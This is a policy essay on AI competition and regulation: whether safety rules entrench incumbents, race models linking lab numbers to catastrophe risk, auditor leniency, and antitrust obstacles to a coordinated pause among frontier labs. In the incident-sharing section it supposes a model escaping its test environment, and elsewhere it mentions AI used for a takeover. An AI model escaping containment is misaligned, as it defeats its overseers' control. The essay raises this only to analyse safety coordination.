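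California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a clearer test of the theory that incumbents want strict rules. It would have required documentation and reviews from the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. If such duties mainly hurt rivals, the leading labs should have welcomed them. Instead, as the AI Now Institute recounts, OpenAI opposed the bill 15 months after Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential". Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

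By 2026 the large developers no longer agreed on regulation. In May, technology billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The draft had asked labs to submit models for voluntary testing up to 90 days before release. According to the news digest Mentat, Anthropic and OpenAI had signalled support for the draft, but the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. In July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*, both companies backed a petition for regulation to pace AI development, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed. Semafor's *Debatable* reports that all three companies have begun spending on politics to influence AI rules.

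The record up to 2024 fits Stigler's theory poorly, because the largest developers praised regulation in general but resisted the bills that would have bound them. The theory fits 2026 better. Anthropic and OpenAI now support outside testing, and their revenue makes its cost trivial. Anthropic's support for disclosure laws also matches the staffer's suspicion, because the company had published its own safety framework in 2023, two years before California required one.

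Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back competitors, because the first company to build a much stronger model would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

### Europe's privacy law as a test

Rights-based rules can also favour large companies. The best evidence concerns the GDPR, which applies to businesses of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertisements, measure their audiences and host content. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for vendors had risen by 17 percent, from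 146 to 171.

Smaller vendors lost the most. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen slightly.

Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without known privacy tools, such as those that request consent. User consent therefore does not seem to explain the rise, though many people had expected it to, because users might agree more readily to a vendor they recognized. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites themselves chose the larger vendors, perhaps because these offered a better product or seemed less legally risky.

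By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to its earlier level, although advertising vendors were still 6.3 percent more concentrated. These later figures are less reliable than the sudden change in May, because vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to smaller vendors because they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. If so, stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last. The 17 percent rise shows who gained from the law, but the overall index was very low both before and after it, so the law did not turn a competitive market into a monopoly.

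Evidence from mobile apps suggests a larger and longer effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, gives the exact drop in new apps as 47.2 percent. Using a model of supply and demand to compare the long-run market with and without the law, the researchers estimated that the GDPR reduced *consumer surplus*, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

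That last estimate depends on the model's assumptions and must be weighed against the gain in privacy. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, notes that European apps became less intrusive. Some of the missing apps may have been viable only because they collected data they should not have had. The study measured entry and exit rather than market shares, but fewer new apps meant less competition for established ones.

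### Features that favour large companies

Compliance costs that do not vary with company size burdened newcomers more under the GDPR than they are likely to under California's safety law, which has a revenue test. Knowing which camp proposed a rule therefore does little to show whom it protects, since either camp's rules can have the same design problems.

| Design feature | Where it could arise in safety rules | Where it could arise in competition or rights rules |
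|---|---|---|
| The same cost for every company | Mandatory audits with no revenue threshold | GDPR duties for a small app maker |
| Permission that companies must seek or renew | A licence for each new model | Yearly requalification for Google's search data |
| Standards based on incumbents' practices | A standards body that the largest labs fund | A common cloud interface copied from the largest provider |
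| Liability that makes customers cautious | Cloud providers turning away unfamiliar developers | Websites dropping small vendors |

Informal permission is probably the most harmful of these, because a company without contacts may not even know what it has to prove. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would reduce the insiders' advantage. Standards would entrench current practice less if they stated the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. A public certificate could also reassure customers who would otherwise buy only from a well-known supplier.

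Exempting small companies is the simplest way to remove the cost, but it is unsafe when a small company builds a dangerous model. The government could instead require the tests and pay for them. At the hypothetical $10 million per developer, tests for ten small developers would cost $100 million a year. A levy of about 0.15 percent on the revenue of one developer that takes in $68 billion a year would cover it.

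## Whether more competition makes AI less safe

Antitrust lawyers object when a safety rule leaves fewer companies in the market. Some AI risk researchers would welcome that result, because they think rivalry makes each developer less careful. If they are right, antitrust and safety regulation work against each other, since merger control and fair-access rules exist to keep more companies in the market.

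### A race with two teams and with five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

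A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n* among *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

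*se/µ = 1/n*, so *s = µ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1.

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. When a team has more rivals, its own caution is less likely to affect the outcome, so it loses less by being careless.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with *µ* = 1.

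| What each team knows | Hostility (*e*) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility between AI developers always improves safety. Developers take more risks when they know about each other's progress than when they know nothing, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

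More teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* = 5), hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The risk then falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Otherwise, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which merger control often tries to prevent.

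### What the result depends on

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The mechanism itself depends on several strong assumptions: even the smallest lead decides the race, only the winner's AI is dangerous, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and teams choose once without reacting to each other.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck affects who wins. Luck usually makes races safer because a small lead is worth less. Unless small leads are very decisive, races are also safer when everyone's capabilities are public rather than private, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. But the danger is greater when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's.

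*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that when an unsafe developer has a setback, only that developer suffers and loses its gains, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. This assumption fits a faulty product better than an epidemic, which would also harm others.

The outcome can also change when companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can speed up or pause at any time. They race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back without government intervention when it is high. In between, they may do either. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because a company that speeds up secretly can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

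*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result. It assumes that a catastrophe would harm every player equally, so the harm cancels out of each player's decision and even an enormous danger deters no one. The disagreement is about whether a company makes itself safer by pausing. If there are only two companies, the leader can reduce the danger considerably by pausing, but with about five frontier labs only months apart, another lab would soon take the lead, so the gloomier assumption is more plausible.

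A company that has fallen behind may be the most dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game risk far less than a company does, so this is only weak evidence about how AI companies behave. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state may hold back from a risky technology if it is not very capable or if its rivals are only moderately hostile.

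### How much the number of labs matters

Economists disagree about how further entry affects safety once two companies are competing. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone. Risk rises when a second developer enters, but it is lower with three or more than with two, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. This result holds only if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

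A year later the same economist helped develop a model with nearly the opposite result. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

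This model also applies to antitrust remedies for chips and cloud computing. If those remedies made computing cheaper, AGI would arrive sooner. The extra resources could still make AGI safer if few companies were in the race, because each could do more safety work, but they would make it more dangerous if there were many.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which AI speeds up AI research. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. If a common rule set the pace for three labs, it would be 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. For these figures, Gan also assumes that a new lab raises the industry's total danger only if some lab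 speeds up. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

The figures from Gan's model are more useful for comparison than for their absolute level. Going from three labs to five adds 6 percentage points to the risk, while a shared limit on speed removes 69, so the limit matters far more than the number of labs once there are several. If every lab raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would also race faster. Gan concludes that audits under the White House accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

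### The dangers of a single developer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lone team would take every precaution, because the only reason to cut safety is to beat a rival. A real monopolist can also gain from cutting safety, because it earns money sooner by releasing its product sooner, and customers with no alternative cannot punish it for carelessness.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when a monopolist would release a system at the best time for society. The ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for must equal the ratio of its customers' gain to its profit. For example, if customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the monopolist has the right incentive when it pays for a quarter of any harm. If the law makes it pay for only a tenth, it may release the system too early, even though it has no competitors.

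Employees also have more influence when they can leave for a competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that several safety researchers resigned from leading labs, including OpenAI, in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority. Their resignations are evidence that labs are racing, but if there were only one developer, researchers with the same concerns would have to stay or give up frontier work.

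A single supplier also creates a single point of failure, because one flaw in a model that banks and hospitals all depend on can disrupt them all at once. More suppliers help only if their systems fail in different ways, but today's developers use similar methods. According to Choi and colleagues, this similarity can also encourage early release. A company whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more to gain by reaching the market first.

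Concentrated control could itself be catastrophic. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but terrible outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The race model leaves this out because any working AI counts as a success in it, even if the winner uses that AI to seize power. Merging the frontier labs might make an accident less likely and a takeover more likely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

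### When competition rewards care

Competition can also make companies more careful. A bank can drop an AI supplier whose product leaks customers' data, but only if another supplier exists. Other industries provide some evidence for this effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study by Jie Chen and colleagues, which found that corporate misconduct fell significantly in industries where large tariff cuts exposed companies to foreign rivals. Companies under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Misconduct hurt a company's later performance in its market only if the company faced such pressure.

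That discipline works when a company pays for the harm it does. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer's is $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competing AI companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks. It proposes compulsory insurance, so that insurers would require minimum safeguards.

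### Lenient emissions tests

The effect of competition can reverse when customers want a company to break the rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities could not compete on price. Drivers wanted to pass, and a facility that passed them could hope for years of repair work. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

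The researchers counted how many rivals each facility had within a fifth of a mile. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or about 0.09 after they adjusted for differences in the cars, the area and the year. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one extra rival led facilities to pass about 1 in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues tested other explanations, such as that cars in busy areas were cleaner or that mechanics learned tricks from their neighbours. They looked at 442 facilities that inspected only their owners' fleets, such as police cars. These facilities had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. At the other facilities, competition had the largest effect on cars whose results were easiest to fake. New facilities were more likely than established ones to become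 lenient when they faced competition.

The fleet comparison makes competition for customers the most likely cause, although each rival had a small effect and the researchers could not place facilities at random. Supervision did not eliminate the problem, even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

### Mixed evidence from banking

Banks resemble AI developers in that their failure can hurt people who never dealt with them. Competition may reduce the profits that give a bank's owners a reason to protect it, leading them to take larger risks. But competition may also lower interest rates on loans, which makes borrowers less likely to default. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, systemic crises seemed to become more common as governments opened banking to competition, but that pattern alone does not show whether either caused the other.

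*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) collected 598 estimates of the relationship between bank competition and stability from 31 studies. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability, and together they suggested little connection between the two. But competition appears to increase risk-taking more in countries with generous deposit insurance, where others bear part of the loss. Competition could likewise increase risk-taking among AI developers, because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

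### Developers and their auditors

Most customers of an AI developer want its product to work, whereas many drivers in New York wanted a false result. Competition among developers should therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as accuracy and data security. It gives developers much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, and customers may prefer a model that arrives sooner or refuses fewer requests. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, which is the kind of response the race model predicts.

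This is a reason for common safety rules, but only a weak argument against most antitrust remedies. Making Google sell its cloud business, for example, would not change the number of frontier labs. The race models are more relevant to a merger between two frontier labs, where a regulator would have to weigh having fewer labs in the race against more concentrated power.

The emissions study applies much more directly to AI auditors. A developer that chooses its own auditor wants a favourable report, and with only about five frontier labs, an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its business. Most AI auditors are also new, like the New York facilities that were quickest to offer leniency. Unlike New York's garages, AI auditors can compete on price, but a cheaper audit may also be less thorough. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where the entry of a third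 bond-rating agency led to higher ratings.

The economist Thanassoulis shows that markets with many small competitors can resist misconduct if companies respond to new entrants by specialising. An auditor known for its expertise in biological risks, for instance, would have less need to attract clients by being lenient. But a regulator need not rely on specialisation. If it assigned the auditors, as in the Gujarat trial, it could make them compete on accuracy by giving more work to those whose findings were confirmed by independent checks.

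## When rivals agree to slow down: antitrust law and safety agreements

In Gan's race model, a shared limit on speed reduces risk far more than changing the number of labs does. Frontier labs could try to set such a limit themselves by agreeing to slow down. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court might see a joint delay of new AI models as that kind of agreement.

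### Two tests for agreements among rivals

Courts apply the *per se rule* to a few kinds of agreements that almost always harm competition, mainly those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Once the plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants cannot justify it by showing that they had good reasons or that it had benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, usually in a defined market. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit, and the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

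If two labs agree to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots so that both can afford safety research, the per se rule applies, and the research is no defence. If they build a test for biological risks together and go on competing in everything else, the rule of reason applies, and they would probably win an antitrust case.

Courts sometimes spare an output restriction from the per se rule. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court accepted that sports teams must agree on some rules or there would be no games to sell. The Court applied the rule of reason but still struck down the broadcast limits. Labs would find this exception hard to use, because a company can build an AI model without an agreement with its rivals. They might do better to argue that judges have little experience with this type of arrangement,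 another ground the Court has recognised.

The choice of test matters because so many parties can sue. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and customers can all bring cases, and customers who win receive three times their losses. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $120 million and the damages would be $360 million.

### The engineers who pleaded safety

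In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public better, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

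Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a safety defence might fail because of this case, even under the rule of reason. Felstead adds that a lab's lawyer might distinguish the case by arguing that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the labs.

The second half of that distinction is weak, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. A stronger difference is that the engineers banned price bidding on every project, dangerous or not, whereas labs could limit a pause to models that had failed a specific test. Such a pause would be a narrower restriction, but the labs would still have to persuade a judge that competition is sometimes too dangerous, which the Court refused to accept.

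Labs have a stronger legal defence when they argue that their agreement helps competition. For instance, customers can compare products more easily when every developer runs the same safety test, and the rule of reason recognises that benefit. The strength of this argument depends on what the labs agree to do.

### Incident reports and common tests

Sharing reports of safety incidents is the easiest case, because it doesn't require any lab to sell less or charge more. If one lab reports that a model escaped from its test environment, other labs can check whether theirs could escape in the same way.

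The risk comes from including commercial details in a report. Rivals can't learn a company's plans from a description of the fault in the test environment. But if the report also showed that the fault appeared in a model due for release in October at half the current price, they could use that information to decide when to release their own models and how much to charge. Courts can treat such exchanges as a means of collusion even without a formal agreement between the companies. Felstead adds that a rival might work out commercial secrets just by testing an unreleased model.

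Labs already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has published few details. A 2015 law on cybersecurity gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. The exemption would clearly cover a report that hackers had tried to steal a model, but it is less clear that it would cover a report that a model had broken out by itself.

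Common testing standards are also fairly safe under antitrust law, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that they may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. If so, legal doubt made the tests less useful, because testing a model before release can prevent harm instead of only discovering it afterward.

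A standard can still shut out competitors, particularly if the largest labs write it around their own practices. If every lab promises not to sell a model that fails the common test, the standard becomes an agreement about output.

### A pause triggered by a shared auditor

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such an agreement in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal that Felstead uses to compare legal risks. It has five steps:

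1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and refining it, and also stops work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. No one publishes related research.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

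In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and no contract with the other labs. Each lab promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed.

If five labs join and the first lab's model turns out to give real help with biological weapons, the auditor notifies the other four, and they stop work on similar models for two months. The second lab's model is delayed even if it passed every test, because a competitor's model failed. Felstead points out that this works like a joint restriction on output.

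Even if each lab signs a separate contract with the same intermediary, courts can treat the contracts as a single conspiracy among the labs if each signed because it expected the others to sign. Courts could easily infer that expectation here, since no lab would want to stop work whenever a competitor failed a test unless its competitors had promised the same.

The auditor still improves the labs' position. If it is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion, the labs cannot easily use it to delay a product for commercial reasons. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for the rule of reason. He also raises the possibility that the auditor counts as a standard-setting body, which a 1993 statute protects from the per se rule.

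Labs could avoid the antitrust problem by not promising one another to stop. In Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version, each developer learns of a failure and decides alone, under public pressure, whether to stop. Section 1 does not apply without an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because rivals act alike. But a lab that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to stop.

### A pact that works is a pact that can be proved

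A formal pact to pause solves that problem by binding every lab to stop on the same terms. It is also the kind of agreement most likely to fall under the per se rule, because competitors would be agreeing in writing not to develop or sell their main products.

By June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had set out what a credible pause would need. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

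| Feature of the pact | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each lab knows what the others will do | The companies made an agreement |
| Notice of failed tests | All of them stop at the same time | They acted together |
| Inspection of rivals' computers | No lab can secretly continue | They policed each other's output |
| Penalties for cheating | Continuing costs more than it gains | The restriction was binding |

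Penalties best show the conflict between safety agreements and antitrust law. Suppose a lab could gain $2 billion by secretly training through a pause, and inspectors would catch it 80 percent of the time. Without a penalty, the lab does better by cheating. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.8). But a contract requiring a company to pay its competitors that much for improving its product too soon would make an antitrust plaintiff's case very easy.

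A weaker commitment of this kind already exists. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says the company would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". Those agreements might breach Section 1. But the clause may never take effect, because the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or say how close one must be.

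### Amodei asks for a waiver

The legal question became urgent in the second week of September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wanted every lab to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would need to permit the discussions but would not have to join them.

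Sam Altman replied within about a day, Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

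FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September, telling an audience at Georgetown University that companies asking for both "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" set off "all of my alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulations would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and was giving a personal opinion.

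Ferguson accepts some cooperation between rivals. As a commissioner in December 2024, he dissented when the FTC withdrew its guidelines on the subject. He was worried about the combination of requests, and the worry is reasonable. Granting either request alone would leave some check on the large labs, because rivals can undercut a cartel and antitrust law still applies to companies behind a regulatory barrier. Granting both would remove much of that protection. But the argument is weaker against a waiver that covers only safety discussions, which is what Amodei had requested.

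### The exemption in the defence bill

Congress had already been working on an exemption that went further than Amodei's request. In June, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed one in the House of Representatives. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a very similar amendment to the annual defence bill (amendment 6561, Congressional Record, 13 July 2026).

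Both texts would let companies exchange information and assistance on defined AI security risks. The risks include AI help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, theft by foreign powers, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control. A second clause would let companies coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, testing, release or use of AI, which would cover a pause.

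To use the second clause, the companies would first have to describe the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the Attorney General and, under the House text, to the FTC. They would not need approval, but in court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. The House text would also let either agency seek an injunction against companies not acting in good faith.

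The drafting has two weaknesses. The amendments exclude price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from the exemption, but only in the clause on information and assistance. The clause on delays is limited only by its exclusive-purpose requirement. The House text also keeps the companies' notices secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. A better version would apply the exclusions to both clauses, put an end date on every pause and publish a summary of each notice.

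Ten days after submitting their amendment, the senators introduced a separate bill, S. 5105, which went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). They presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), lists support from Google, the Heritage Foundation and safety groups such as Encode AI, but does not mention delays. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that sharing threat information is uncontroversial, but not much evidence of support for a joint pause.

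In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when customers sued the labs the next day, so the labs could not rely on it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four AI users from Florida and California filed the case in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed class of customers. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes this as a potential harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an order against the alleged agreement.

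Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay is the offer and Altman's reply is the acceptance. Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not need to claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Stan notes that they do not.

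The plaintiffs also cite the companies' request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that the companies asked whether coordination was lawful only because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without an answer proves intent. If courts accept this reasoning, cautious labs will be less willing to ask the government for permission, even though antitrust enforcers should want them to ask.

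Companies can collude in public. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a conference call for investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. Valassis had described fairly specific terms, while Amodei and Altman agreed more generally that AI should advance more slowly. Their one clear shared commitment, access for evaluators, does not limit output. Musk's three words are even less specific. Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes weeks of joint work, though not what the companies decided.

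Anthropic's delay in training its next model helps the plaintiffs only if they can show it was part of an agreement with the other labs.

*Buist* was less than three months old in early December. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the complaint must first allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. If it passes that test, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which would matter far more than the posts.

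The companies' request, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging," went further than Amodei's narrow waiver. According to Law360, they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption is harder to defend because a company could use it to protect its market position as well as the public.

### What existing law can already do

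The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidance without waiting for Congress. Their old guidelines, published in 2000, described "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge collaborations. One covered companies with a combined market share of at most 20 percent. Another covered research projects that faced at least three independent competing efforts.

These zones would not help with a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had 67 percent of business spending on models in 2025, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. With about five frontier labs, a project between two of them would leave three competitors and just qualify. Adding a third lab would disqualify it, and a pause needs nearly all of them. New guidance would therefore have to mention safety agreements specifically. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions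 ask for such protection. But guidance describes only how the agencies will behave, and it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

Business review letters, which Singh proposed for Project Glasswing, have the same limit. The Justice Department can respond that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even if it says it does not intend to sue, that describes only its present intention. Felstead suspects that labs have not requested letters because a refusal to state intentions would leave them more exposed than before.

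The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 does bind courts, and it protects joint testing well. It requires them to judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting bodies under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to actual losses, which in the earlier example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. A defendant that wins may also recover its legal fees.

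The act probably does not protect an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a product. An agreement to pause only training might fall outside that exclusion, but a group that exists to stop research is hard to describe as a research venture. Felstead proposes an amendment that would allow restrictions on output in response to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

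Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult an industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence. Companies that carry out these agreements gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Section 708 could also cover a pause meant to guard against cyberattacks or biological weapons. However, the president would have to support the agreement, and this administration has rejected the companies' request.

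| Route | Who must act | Would it cover a pause? | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | If they write it in | None that binds a court |
| Business review letter | Labs ask; Justice Department answers | If the department agrees | None |
| 1993 research statute | Congress, by amending it | Not as it stands | Rule of reason; single damages |
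| Defense Production Act | The president | If national defence requires it | A defence for approved actions |
| Exemption in the 2026 amendments | Congress; labs then give notice | Yes | A defence that the labs must prove |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes | Strong, since obeying a law is no conspiracy |

### A duty instead of an agreement

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop when a model crossed a capability threshold, none would need a promise from its rivals. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would work this way, with a power to block training and a compulsory wait.

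A legal duty would also solve the enforcement problem. The government would carry out inspections and impose fines instead of the labs, so these would no longer be evidence of a conspiracy. The duty would cover labs that refused to join a pact, which no antitrust exemption can do.

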